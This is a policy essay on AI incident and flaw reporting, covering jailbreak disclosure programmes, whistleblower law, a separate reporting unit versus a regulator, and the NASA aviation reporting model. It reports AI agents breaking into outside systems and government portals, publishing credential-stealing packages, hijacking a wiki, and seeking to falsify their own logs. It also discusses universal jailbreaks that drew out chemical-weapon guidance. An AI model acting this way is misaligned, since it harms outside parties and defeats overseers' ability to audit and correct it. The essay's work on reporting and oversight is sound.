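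Either the evaluator or its client should be able to file the report, and both should be responsible for making sure that one of them does. Contracts should not be able to forbid an evaluator from contacting the unit. The evaluator would normally tell its client at the same time, unless it had reason to think the client would destroy evidence.

### Independent researchers

Researchers without a contract are free of a client's influence but have no protection. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) sets out a plan to fix this, based on a paper with 34 authors. Contributors included people from Google, Microsoft, universities and HackerOne, a company that runs reporting programmes for software flaws.

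The plan begins with a standard form, the AI Flaw Report. A researcher records the system, the relevant times, a description of the flaw, how to reproduce it, which policies it violates, and tags that help the recipient set priorities. If the flaw is in a model's output, the report should also state how often the bad output appears. A model may refuse a request 99 times and comply on the hundredth, so the developer can learn little about the size of the problem from a single screenshot.

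Longpre and Appel then ask developers to offer a safe harbour. Terms of service often prohibit "reverse engineering" or automated data collection, which, if read broadly, could include ordinary safety research. A developer would publish rules for testers and promise not to take legal action unless it had evidence that a tester had broken them. This is an improvement, but the promise binds only the company that makes it. A prosecutor could still bring charges, and another company whose model has the same flaw could still sue.

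Shared flaws are also the main reason for the plan's third part, a Disclosure Coordination Center. A trick that works on one model often works on others, so a researcher who tells only one developer leaves the others exposed. The centre would send each report to everyone who could help, including data suppliers, developers, sites that host models, app makers and government agencies. It would set a waiting period before publication and handle requests to extend it. Researchers could also use developers' own reporting pages anonymously while staying in contact about a fix.

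The plan covers far more than dual-use capabilities. Longpre and Appel's examples of harm include bad mental health advice and intimate images made without consent. These harms deserve a reporting channel, but a unit that must warn defenders about weapons and cyberattacks could not handle all the reports. It would make more sense for a general coordination centre to filter them and pass those describing the greatest dangers to the unit, with a direct line to the unit for emergencies.

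By August 2026 developers had adopted little of this for jailbreaks, techniques for getting a model past its safeguards. Universal jailbreaks work across many kinds of harmful request. One of the two people who wrote the August critique had helped find tens to hundreds of them in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete way to report a jailbreak. Both paid for reports on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks through bounty programmes, which researchers could join only if they were accepted and signed a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's terms forbade disclosure without consent even after a fix, and neither company clearly allowed researchers to warn another developer with the same weakness. The companies judged severity themselves, using criteria that researchers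 could not see.

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) left jailbreaks out of their disclosure programmes. Google argued that such programmes do not suit problems that need long-term work across several disciplines, and relied on feedback buttons inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and found that they could report a single bad answer but could not describe a method of attack. SpaceXAI provided an email address, which Barton-Cooper used in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak. The report included redacted evidence that the model had given guidance on a chemical weapon, but Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply.

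The two writers suspect that fear of lawsuits explains some of this silence, because a record that a company knew about a risk could help a plaintiff prove negligence. That is plausible, but an understaffed safety team would send the same automated reply. The rest of the criticism is better supported because it is based on published programme terms.

Some secrecy is necessary, since anyone can use a published jailbreak until the developer blocks it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave agree, and would keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential. Under their proposal, researchers could describe their work in general terms once a fix was in place or an agreed period had passed, and could tell governments and other affected developers immediately. Anthropic's newer channel for cyber jailbreaks of its Fable 5 model already comes close to this, because anyone can submit without a non-disclosure agreement,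 publish at an agreed time and warn other developers. Anthropic set it up after the US government reportedly cut off access to Fable 5 within days of its launch over a suspected jailbreak. The company has no equivalent for biological or chemical risks, which suggests that it chose which channel to open in response to outside pressure.

A longer-term proposal is for a third party to accept reports all year, grade them on one published scale, notify every affected developer and the relevant agencies at the same time, and publish how long fixes take. In July 2026, researchers from six universities released an early version of the intake, a tool called FLARE-AI that sends reports about AI flaws into the process the CERT Coordination Center uses for software. The tool still depends on developers responding to the reports.

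### Employees

Employees may know about a test that managers cut short, or a warning that nobody followed up. OpenAI staff, for instance, noticed the agents' unintended internet access weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. If a disclosure system takes reports only from the company, such warnings won't reach it until the company decides they matter.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has barred AI developers from preventing or punishing reports by covered employees to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to each person who reports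 through it, and brief officers and directors every quarter.

SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It excludes contractors. It also excludes an engineer on another team who finds the same evidence, and that engineer would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which is mostly about reports of lawbreaking. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of critical safety incidents, including from members of the public, but SB 53 does not name it among the protected recipients. A law that creates a reporting unit should name that unit as a protected recipient.

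The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive protects a wider group, including employees, contractors, trainees and former staff. Since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act. People may report to an authority without going to the company first, and the authority must normally acknowledge the report within seven days and give feedback within three months. The AI Office opened a confidential online tool for such reports in November 2025. But the directive covers reports about breaches of law, so an employee who reports a dangerous capability that no rule prohibits has much weaker protection.

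The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced in May 2025, would best fit such a case. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law, a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if that failure broke no law. The bill would also prevent companies from using employment contracts to waive these rights.

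All of these people need a channel that works outside the company's network, because an employer can read messages on its own systems. The channel should also let anonymous reporters return to answer questions, since first reports from frightened people are often incomplete.

### Cloud, hosting and DNA companies

Suppliers see only part of what their customers do. A cloud provider knows who rents its computers and how much they use, and may notice someone copying very large files out of an account, but it usually promises not to look at what customers run. A DNA-synthesis company can read the sequence a customer orders but cannot tell whether an AI model helped design it. Either company risks losing business if it reports a customer on suspicion, and may also breach a confidentiality agreement.

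Partial evidence is still worth collecting. When Hugging Face announced the July intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible, a reporting unit could have asked every large developer that day to search its logs for traffic to Hugging Face. Suppliers need a short form that accepts partial evidence, clear legal permission to identify a customer to the unit, and a reply saying whether their suspicion led to a finding.

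### Theft, misuse and copying

Reports about outside attackers need separate handling, because the company making the report is usually a victim and the attacker may be watching its response.

Reports of attempted theft of model weights are the most urgent kind of threat report. A thief who has the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the stolen copy. The company may see only an unusual login or a large data transfer. Other developers need the technical signs of the attack within hours because the same group may be targeting them too, but counter-intelligence staff may want everyone else to stay quiet while they trace the attack. The company should not use its own email to make the first report, since the intruder may be reading it.

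States and criminals who misuse AI leave traces in their accounts and prompts. The Future of Life Institute credits OpenAI and Anthropic with publishing detailed reports on users they caught running influence operations or writing malware. Other companies can learn from these reports what to look for, but the reports describe operations that the company has already disrupted. A banned user can open an account with a competitor the same day, so companies need to share identifying details faster than they can publish reports. China's 2023 rules for generative AI require providers to report unlawful content and misuse by users to the authorities, but the rules are mainly about controlling content and were not written with catastrophic risks in mind.

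Large-scale copying of a model's outputs is harder to classify. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of another. Companies routinely do this with their own models, so distillation alone is not evidence of wrongdoing. A rival may also do it without permission by spreading millions of questions over many accounts under false names, each resembling an ordinary customer's. The loss is largely commercial, but the copy may gain a dangerous skill without the original's safeguards. A unit should accept such reports only when they show large-scale deception and a capability that matters for security, because it could otherwise become a place for companies to complain about competitors.

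### Sharing between developers and with government

Members of the Frontier Model Forum already share some of this information under an agreement of March 2025, which also covers Amazon and Microsoft. They share information about flaws, including jailbreaks and poisoned training data, and about threats, including likely attackers, their methods and the technical traces they leave. Recipients may use this information only for safety and security, for instance to improve tests or detect intruders. The agreement does not explicitly mention copying of model outputs, though accounts opened under false names might count as unauthorised access.

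The Frontier Model Forum said in its May 2026 issue brief that the first year of sharing had led to concrete improvements at member firms, but it published no figures. Its listed members do not include SpaceXAI or the Chinese developers. The brief mainly adds warnings about the design of reporting rules. Deadlines should allow for companies that have not yet found the root cause. Requiring reports does not ensure that the recipient can respond, as Services Australia's daily inbox check later showed. Joining a sharing group should not expose a company to reporting duties, because the company would then share less.

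The Forum would also leave most near misses to voluntary sharing, which conflicts with a mandatory log. Its preference is unsurprising because it represents companies that would have to keep the log, but its concern about candour is reasonable. A law could address that concern by tying the duty to report to the event, so that a frank call to a competitor would neither start a deadline nor replace a report.

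Governments must also share information with developers. An intelligence service may learn that a foreign group plans to steal a model's weights while the company sees nothing unusual. Much knowledge about weapons is secret, so a developer may not recognise which of its model's answers are dangerous until a government specialist suggests what to test. Some of this sharing would need a classified setting, such as a fusion centre where officials and cleared company staff work together. As of May, the Forum was still exploring how to share information with governments.

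Kolt and colleagues' rule that only contributors receive information would encourage companies to take part, and it suits routine lessons and test methods. It should not apply to urgent warnings. If a government knows that thieves are targeting a developer that has never filed a report, withholding the warning would put the public at risk as well as the company.

### What a first report should contain

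The EU's code of practice calls for more information than fits in a brief early notice, including the chain of events and a root-cause analysis, but allows it to be submitted in stages. An initial report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, followed by updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The fields below combine parts of the code's list and of the AI Flaw Report with details whose absence caused problems in 2026. The right-hand column fills them in for the Medicare breach, using information that later became public.

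| Field | What the finder writes | Medicare breach |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | A person who can answer at any hour, or a code for an anonymous finder | OpenAI's security team |
| Type | Capability, incident, near miss or external threat | Incident |
| System | Model, version, who can use it and which safeguards were on | Experimental internal model without the usual safeguards |
| Times | When it happened and when the finder noticed | 19 June in Australia; by 12 August |
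| Events | A few plain sentences | An agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal and read non-public files |
| Affected parties | Everyone who may need to act | Services Australia, with related activity at three other agencies |
| Harm | Known damage, and whether it is continuing | No sign of access to individual records |
| Doubts | What the finder has not confirmed | Whether the agent obtained credentials; whether the portal allowed guest access |
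| Spread | How often it happens, and whether other models or companies may have the problem | Agents reached several government sites |
| Evidence | Which records exist and who is keeping them | OpenAI's activity logs |
| Already told | Names and dates | No Australian agency before 10 September |
| Limits | Who must not see the report yet, and why | No publication until the agency had secured the portal |

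The field for doubts would have been useful in this case. OpenAI said in its email that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but later said publicly that the model had retrieved some. The Record examined old versions of the portal and found that the site may have invited guests to send the kind of query the agent used. An agency can start work before settling either point, as long as it knows that both are unresolved.

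A finder who has instructions for reproducing a dangerous capability should say so in the first report, but send them only once the unit has provided a secure way to do so. The unit should require only a contact, a description of what happened and the affected parties in that report, because an employee or a cloud company may know nothing else.

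## Deciding whether the unit should be separate from the regulator

A good first report records what failed, when the company noticed and whom it had not yet warned. Hoefer points out that such a record could be as useful to a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. Companies know this, and supporters of a separate reporting unit suspect that companies report less as a result.

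### The argument for separation

The argument for separation is that the people who know most about a dangerous event are often the ones a regulator could punish for it, and fear of punishment makes them less willing to report. They would tell more to a body that cannot punish them, and society would gain more from the extra reports than it would lose by giving up some penalties.

Companies usually know the most, though outsiders spot more than the argument implies. Hugging Face itself detected the agents that attacked it. Outside researchers found that OpenAI agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki and written roughly 18,000 posts in two months, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Researchers also exposed a May 2026 episode at RubyGems, a public registry of software packages. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If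 We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents flooded the registry with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. But outsiders could see only what the agents did in public. METR needed OpenAI's transcripts to learn why the agents attacked Hugging Face, and only OpenAI knew that its staff had noticed unintended internet access in late May.

The evidence that fear suppresses reporting is strongest for individuals. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, by Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, cites studies in which fear of identification and reprisal was a main reason people didn't report, even when the system was anonymous. Companies are harder to study, because a company that hides something successfully leaves no data. In one of the paper's examples, US rules were unclear about which documents on safety defects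 car manufacturers had to hand over. The regulator learned little from the manufacturers, who denied that defects existed, answered in misleading language and said the problems had nothing to do with safety. One of them later recalled vehicles for exactly the problems the regulator had identified.

Whether separation reduces the fear of reporting depends on who else can obtain the report. A plaintiff's lawyer may be able to demand it in court, another agency may subpoena it, and an official may leak it. Sending reports to a different agency changes none of this unless the law also restricts how others can use them. Doubts about whether a reporting system works can also discourage participation. The US railway regulator modeled its system on the one NASA runs for aviation and hired NASA to run it. Wei and Heim note that only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some of those left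 because they thought the system was ineffective.

Giving up penalties in exchange for reports looks worthwhile for near misses. The regulator would probably never have heard of a near miss if the company had stayed silent, so the government gives up a penalty it was unlikely to impose. There are also many near misses to learn from. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm.

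Separating the unit from the regulator looks less worthwhile for serious harm, which a regulator often hears about anyway. Enforcement can also protect people. A 2023 study by Kesari found that requiring companies to report cybersecurity incidents to state attorneys general, who can sue them, cut consumer complaints of identity theft by an average of 10.1%. Companies may have become more careful because they expected to have to report.

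### A simple model of the decision

The following model is only illustrative. A company has discovered an event and must decide whether to report it. Let *d* be the chance that the event becomes public if the company doesn't report it, *H* the cost to the company if people learn that it hid the event, and *R* the cost of reporting. *R* includes staff time, lawyers, bad publicity and any penalties or lawsuits that follow from the report.

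Silence costs nothing if the secret holds and *H* if it does not, so its expected cost is *d* × *H*. Reporting costs *R* for certain. A company that cares only about its expected costs therefore reports when

*d* × *H* > *R*

The figures in this table are invented.

| | Visible breach | Near miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chance it comes out anyway (*d*) | 90% | 5% |
| Cost if hidden and exposed (*H*) | $100 million | $20 million |
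| Expected cost of silence (*d* × *H*) | $90 million | $1 million |
| Cost of reporting to a regulator (*R*) | $20 million | $5 million |
| Does the company tell the regulator? | Yes | No |
| Cost of reporting to a separate unit (*R*) | $15 million | $0.5 million |
| Does the company tell the unit? | Yes | Yes |

The company will report the breach whether or not the unit is separate from the regulator. It would still tell the regulator if doing so cost four times as much. Reporting to a separate unit also saves it little, because the regulator will read about the breach in the news and start asking questions. With the near miss, most of the cost of reporting comes from the regulator's reaction. A separate unit removes that cost, which brings *R* below the $1 million that silence costs on average, so the company now reports the near miss.

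Separation changes whether a company reports only when *d* × *H* falls between the two values of *R*. If a near miss has almost no chance of coming out, the company will not report it even to a friendly unit where reporting costs little, because it saves half a million dollars by doing nothing. The unit then has to offer something in return, such as early warnings drawn from other companies' reports. The railway companies that left their scheme apparently thought they were getting nothing back.

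The model leaves out a lot. It treats a company as a single person, although the engineer who noticed the near miss and the lawyer who advises silence face quite different consequences. It also treats reporting as a yes-or-no choice, although the car manufacturers' replies show how much depends on what the report contains.

### Other ways to change the calculation

Separation lowers *R*, but a government can also raise *d* or *H*. For the near miss in the table, the company would tell even the regulator if the chance of exposure rose above 25%. Audits and protection for employees who speak up could raise that chance. But audits depend on surviving records, and OpenAI's agents looked for ways to falsify theirs. The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA calls for tamper-resistant logs but is voluntary. LawAI, a legal research institute, has recommended amending California's SB 53 to require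 developers to preserve evidence of an incident for five years and to let the state compel records and testimony.

Penalties for concealment raise *H*. With *d* at 5%, *H* would have to exceed $100 million before the company told the regulator. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would add only $50,000 to the expected cost of silence. The Next Web reports that the European Union's maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater, and that it can also apply to companies that supply incomplete information. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, a 5% chance of the maximum EU fine would add $15 million, three times the cost of reporting the near miss. But few companies would expect the maximum, and a company can be fined for silence only if the law required a report. Bastians and Herbosch consider it unclear whether the EU's duty covers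 near misses at all.

Heavy penalties also discourage companies from looking for near misses, so LawAI would add a duty to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) describe the same problem with risk assessments. If a company must report only what its own assessments find, and no rule sets a minimum standard for those assessments, it has an incentive to do fewer or less rigorous ones.

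Audits and penalties are useful mainly for getting reports filed, because a company's lawyers can satisfy a mandatory form with a few accurate but unhelpful sentences. Engineers are more likely to add that they had seen the same behaviour earlier and not understood it if the recipient cannot use the admission against their employer.

### Independence from whom

Independence from enforcement means the unit cannot fine a company or order it to change what it does, and does not pass reports to anyone who can. The power to order changes matters as much as the power to fine, because a developer racing its competitors may fear a two-month halt to training more than a penalty of several million dollars.

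Researchers whose tests may have broken the law will not report to a unit that the police run. An intelligence agency that learns of a software flaw may want to exploit it before anyone repairs it, which conflicts with the unit's job of warning defenders. But the unit needs help from both police and intelligence agencies when a foreign group tries to steal a model's weights. It could send them reports of theft and ask for their help with other reports, without giving them standing access to everything it receives.

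A unit can also be too close to AI developers. If they funded it and lent it staff, they might find it easy to talk to, but outside researchers would have less reason to trust it with a complaint about one of its funders. A small developer might also worry that an employee on loan from a larger one would read its report.

Political independence means that a minister or president cannot make the unit bury a report on a friendly company or publicise one on an unfriendly company. Long fixed terms for the unit's head and a budget set several years ahead would make such interference harder.

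A body can have one kind of independence without the others. Emil Michael, who is designing the federal process for reporting incidents, works at the Department of War, which does not regulate AI developers but is in a legal dispute with one. According to a commentary on LawAI's site, the department excluded Anthropic from part of its supply chain in March 2026, after the company refused to let it use Claude for domestic mass surveillance or in fully autonomous weapons. A federal appeals court upheld the exclusion, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing. If the department also received the incident reports, Anthropic would be reporting its failures to the agency it is fighting in court.

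### Nine industries and an opposing design

Wei and Heim examined US reporting systems in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Regulators usually receive the reports when the law requires companies to file them, and the aim is to hold somebody responsible. Agencies without regulatory powers generally do not punish, and they collect reports so that others can learn from them. Few systems achieve both accountability and learning, because the two call for opposite designs. Wei and Heim suggest that a government wanting both may need several single-purpose systems.

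They also give a reason for separation unrelated to companies' fears. A regulator may not want to invite reports that make its own oversight look bad, while a body that never approved or inspected anything has less to be embarrassed about.

Wei and Heim support copying aviation only cautiously. AI developers compete hard and have been reluctant to share details of their models and training data, harms from general-purpose AI spread across many industries, and labour unions, which help run some of aviation's voluntary programmes, hardly exist in AI companies. Wei and Heim chose industries with well-established reporting and sorted their systems by design. They did not measure how many more reports an agency received because it lacked regulatory powers. Their comparison therefore supports separate channels for separate purposes, but cannot show how much of a channel's success comes from separation.

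CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reaches a compatible conclusion in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*. It proposes a system that combines mandatory, voluntary and public reporting, with an independent agency to investigate the causes of significant incidents.

*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (Ortega, 2025) takes nearly the opposite view. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. The case might claim that the model cannot help a certain kind of attacker carry out a certain kind of cyberattack. Any later event that weakened one of those claims would count as an incident, and the developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. The agency could coordinate an emergency response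 and investigate the cause by testing the model from outside and, to some extent, examining its internal workings. It could then require all relevant developers, not only the one that reported, to change their safety and security procedures.

Ortega's definition of an incident has the advantage that developers would decide before release what counts as one. But a vague safety case contains fewer claims that an event could weaken, so someone would have to check the cases. Applying changes to every relevant developer also reduces the disadvantage of reporting, since competitors must pay for the same improvements. The developer that reports would still have to expect an investigation and an order.

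Ortega cites nuclear power, research on dangerous biological agents, and aviation as precedents. The nuclear regulator combines these roles, but in aviation one agency investigates accidents and another writes the rules. The aviation example therefore provides more support for the powers Ortega wants than for putting them in a single agency.

The two approaches conflict less than they seem, because Ortega considers only the most extreme threats from models already in public use. When a released model is helping someone attack a power grid, officials need to be able to give orders within hours, and the company would struggle to hide the event for long. This is the visible breach in the table, where separation adds little. Ortega's design would do less to get a company to report a strange result from an internal test, which it could easily keep to itself.

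### Objections

A unit that depends on voluntary reports has to stay on good terms with the companies that send them, so it may start to delay or soften warnings that would embarrass a regular contributor. Wei and Heim note that the US aviation regulator built a highly collaborative relationship with industry through its voluntary programmes, and that a similar relationship in AI could raise concerns about capture. Separating the unit from the regulator does not solve this problem and may even make it worse, because the unit has no power to demand information from companies that stop cooperating. But companies have less to gain from capturing a body that cannot grant permissions or waive fines. Public funding would help, as would regular figures on how many warnings the unit sent and how long each took.

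The regulator may also write rules about problems it doesn't understand, because the most revealing reports went to the unit instead. It would still receive mandatory reports of serious harm, conduct its own audits and have the power to demand documents. The unit could also pass on findings without names, for example that three developers had found unintended internet connections in their test environments. That would be enough to justify a rule on test environments, though not a case against any one company. But removing names works much less well in AI than in aviation, because only a handful of companies train the most advanced models and an expert could often guess which of them a report described.

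Some critics will see separation as an amnesty for reckless companies, and in the model they would be right if the government also made breaches much cheaper to report. A company chooses the cheaper of silence and reporting, so an event costs it the smaller of *d* × *H* and *R*. Separation cuts the expected cost of the near miss from $1 million to $0.5 million, which slightly weakens the company's reason to prevent near misses but lets the unit learn about one that would have stayed secret. Cutting the cost of reporting a breach from $20 million to $1 million would remove most of the company's financial reason to prevent breaches and would gain no reports, because the company would have reported anyway. Governments should therefore reserve strong protections for near misses. The protections should cover the report but not the conduct it describes, so that a regulator who learns of recklessness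 from a victim can still act.

The most practical complaint about separating the unit from the regulator is that it could duplicate reporting. During the first day of an incident, the same few people who are trying to stop it might have to fill in one form for the regulator and another for the unit. Wei and Heim describe a possible solution from the US Coast Guard, whose National Response Center takes reports of everything from oil spills to railway accidents and sends each to the right agency. An AI version would have to withhold some reports from the regulator, because the unit would not be separate in practice if the regulator received every report submitted through the shared system. The form could begin by asking whether the law requires the report. Mandatory reports would go to both the regulator and the unit, and the rest would go only to the unit.

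### The EU AI Office

The AI Office is a regulator that also receives incident reports, so it is a current test of the argument. OpenAI notified it of the Hugging Face breach. In October the office sent requests for information to OpenAI and to Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside systems during tests. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews, the office had found the documents that the companies disclosed voluntarily insufficient. The office asked about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used.

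Fischer and Presta call this an investigation, but the European Commission, which includes the AI Office, had not opened a formal one by 6 December. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson saying the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg had reported two days earlier that formal proceedings could begin in December or January. These could lead to fines, although the AI Act exempts research, and legal experts have questioned whether it covers incidents during testing.

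Another developer could reasonably conclude from this that reporting to the AI Office leads to trouble. Arnold and Llerena warned in July that under voluntary reporting, companies that offer information would face more scrutiny than those that cooperate less. But the sequence does not show that OpenAI's report caused its trouble. The breach and OpenAI's part in it had been public since July, so the office had reason to ask questions with or without a report. The case is also evidence against separation, because the companies' voluntary documents were not good enough and the office could follow up with the authority of a regulator. A separate unit without such powers could only have requested more information.

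A Commission spokesperson confirmed in September that OpenAI had filed no formal report on the RubyGems episode, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI thus reported the Hugging Face breach, which Hugging Face had already made public, but not the RubyGems episode, which outsiders had not yet traced to the company. The model predicts this pattern, but so do other explanations. The Hugging Face breach was more serious as well as more visible. OpenAI said its agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the researchers' claims about attempts to exploit flaws, so it may have thought it had nothing to report. Fear of fines is also a weak explanation for any silence in May, because the AI Office gained its enforcement powers only on 2 August.

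The German wiki would be a useful third case if the facts were clear. The Next Web reported that a Commission spokesperson had confirmed receiving a report on it but would not say when it arrived. Euractiv, however, wrote that OpenAI had not filed one. If OpenAI sent a report only after researchers had exposed the wiki, the case would fit the model.

Bastians and Herbosch suggest that the AI Office could make reporting less risky for developers without creating a separate body. It could announce that it will treat developers that report all their incidents as acting in good faith, and will focus on monitoring them rather than punishing them. The EU's code of practice already states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The office could make this announcement quickly, but companies would have to trust it to keep its word after a serious incident, even if politicians demanded a fine.

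### The US Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces US consumer protection law and had no part in receiving AI incident reports. On 30 September, a day after technology leaders signed a self-regulatory accord at the White House, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) reported the FTC's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic. In early October the White House task force said developers must disclose incidents immediately. By mid-October the FTC had subpoenaed both companies for documents about safety incidents (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. OpenAI said it would "engage constructively" with the agency (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*).

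Within four weeks, one part of the federal government had asked the companies to be candid about this kind of event and another had begun collecting evidence about it. A company assessing the risks of filing a report has to consider every agency that might obtain it, not only the one it reports to.

No public evidence shows that the FTC used anything the companies had told the task force. Its investigation began before the task force demanded disclosure, and the best-known incidents were already in the news. The FTC also has its own legitimate interest, since a company that exaggerates its product's safety may be deceiving its customers.

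There is also no clear evidence that the investigation made companies more secretive. Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and the false police tip in October, after news of the investigation had broken. But Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and Curi (2026) notes in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the demand for testimony arrived on the day the company was pitching to investors. Shareholders can sue over what a company hid from them, so *H* was unusually high. A developer with no plans to sell shares might have kept quiet.

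If a separate reporting unit had existed in October, the FTC could have sent it a subpoena too. Unless the law creating the unit limited what other agencies could demand from it, the companies would have had good reason to treat a report to the unit as a report to the FTC.

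## What separate reporting bodies achieved in aviation, medicine and nuclear power

The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), faced a similar difficulty in the 1970s and dealt with it by giving up access to reports. It pays NASA to collect confidential accounts of mistakes and hazards, and has promised not to ask for them. Several proposals for AI borrow from this arrangement. Medicine and nuclear power also have reporting bodies outside the regulator, but these bodies work differently.

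### The crash of TWA Flight 514

On 1 December 1974, Trans World Airlines Flight 514 diverted to Dulles because crosswinds had stopped landings at Washington National Airport. The Boeing 727 hit Mount Weather in Virginia at about 1,670 feet, killing all 92 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates US air accidents, and its *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975) traces the crash to a misunderstanding. A controller had cleared the crew for their approach when they were 44 miles from the airport, without giving them an altitude limit. The captain thought this meant he could descend at once to 1,800 feet, the minimum height for a later stretch of the approach. The controllers considered the crew responsible for avoiding high ground.

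About six weeks earlier, another airliner had made the same descent on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. A later NASA newsletter, *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996), identifies the airline as United. The pilots reported the incident through United's new internal programme for anonymous reports, and the airline warned its other crews. There was no system for passing the warning to other airlines.

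Fear of punishment explains little of this failure. The United pilots reported the episode, and the FAA learned of it. The US Air Force and TWA itself had also told the FAA that pilots could misinterpret the phrase "cleared for the approach". FAA witnesses testified that they had not known of any potential misunderstanding, but the NTSB concluded that the evidence did not support this testimony. It listed the agency's failure to act on a problem it had known about for several years as a contributing factor. The FAA had the information, but nobody was responsible for passing one airline's warning to the others.

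### From the FAA to NASA

The FAA started its own voluntary reporting programme on 30 April 1975 and promised confidentiality and no punishment. According to *NASA's ASRS*, an article in the trade magazine Aero Crew News, the programme had little success because pilots felt that reporting to the FAA was like confessing a crime to the police. Most stayed silent despite the FAA's repeated assurances.

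On 15 August the FAA signed an agreement for NASA to take over the collection and analysis of reports. The FAA's current guidance, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), explains that NASA could ensure the anonymity of everyone involved and so increase the flow of information. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which the FAA still pays for, opened on 15 April 1976 and received about 400 reports a month at first.

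The change of recipient from the FAA to NASA comes closest in this history to testing the effect of separation alone, because the FAA had already promised not to punish anyone, but it is a weak test. The FAA had run its programme for only three and a half months when it signed the agreement, hardly long enough for pilots across the country to hear of it and decide whether to trust it. The move also changed how securely pilots' names were kept.

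### How NASA handles a report

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* and the FAA's guidance describe the process:

1. Anyone involved in aviation can file a report online or by post. Most reports come from pilots, controllers, cabin crew, dispatchers and mechanics. Airlines can also forward reports from their internal systems.
2. Two analysts screen each report within five working days. If it concerns a crime, NASA sends it to the Justice Department and the FAA with the reporter's name attached. Reports of accidents go to the NTSB and the FAA, also with the name.
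3. If something is unclear, an analyst can telephone the reporter. The analysts are mostly pilots, controllers and mechanics, some of them retired, so they know what to ask.
4. NASA removes details that could identify the people involved. It returns the part of the form with the reporter's name as a receipt, keeps no copy and destroys the original report.
5. If the report describes a hazard, NASA sends an alert without names to an organisation that can do something about it. Urgent alerts go out as bulletins and less urgent ones as notices, and staff discuss some of them with the FAA in a monthly teleconference.
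6. Selected reports go into a public database that airlines, researchers and journalists can search.

The system is confidential rather than anonymous because NASA needs to know who the reporter is for long enough to ask questions by telephone. Afterwards, it keeps no record of the reporter's identity.

NASA does not verify the reports it receives and cannot order anyone to fix a problem. When it issues an alert, it is asking someone else to look into the matter. In 2023, for example, NASA passed on a concern about taxiway markings at Los Angeles airport. The airport replied that the area met the standards but that it would enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge.

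### What the immunity gives and denies

The FAA may not use a report to NASA, or information derived from one, to punish the reporter, unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. But the FAA can still act if it learns of the same mistake from another source, such as a controller who saw it on radar.

The receipt then becomes valuable. The FAA may still record that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if the pilot meets four conditions:

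- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot filed the report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot knew or should have known about it.

A pilot who suspects that somebody noticed a mistake therefore has a good reason to file a report the same evening. The report reduces the penalty if the mistake comes out some other way, which is a stronger incentive than a promise of secrecy alone. Because pilots file some reports as insurance, a large number of reports does not prove that pilots have become more public-spirited.

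### Half a century of reports

NASA received 2,568 reports in March 1996 and averaged 8,841 a month in 2023. Its anniversary newsletter, *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), gives the current rate as generally more than 10,000 a month and the total as over 2.3 million. February 2026 was a quieter month, with 8,846 reports, 53% of them from airline and air taxi pilots and 3% from controllers. NASA issued 36 alerts that month, one for every 246 reports.

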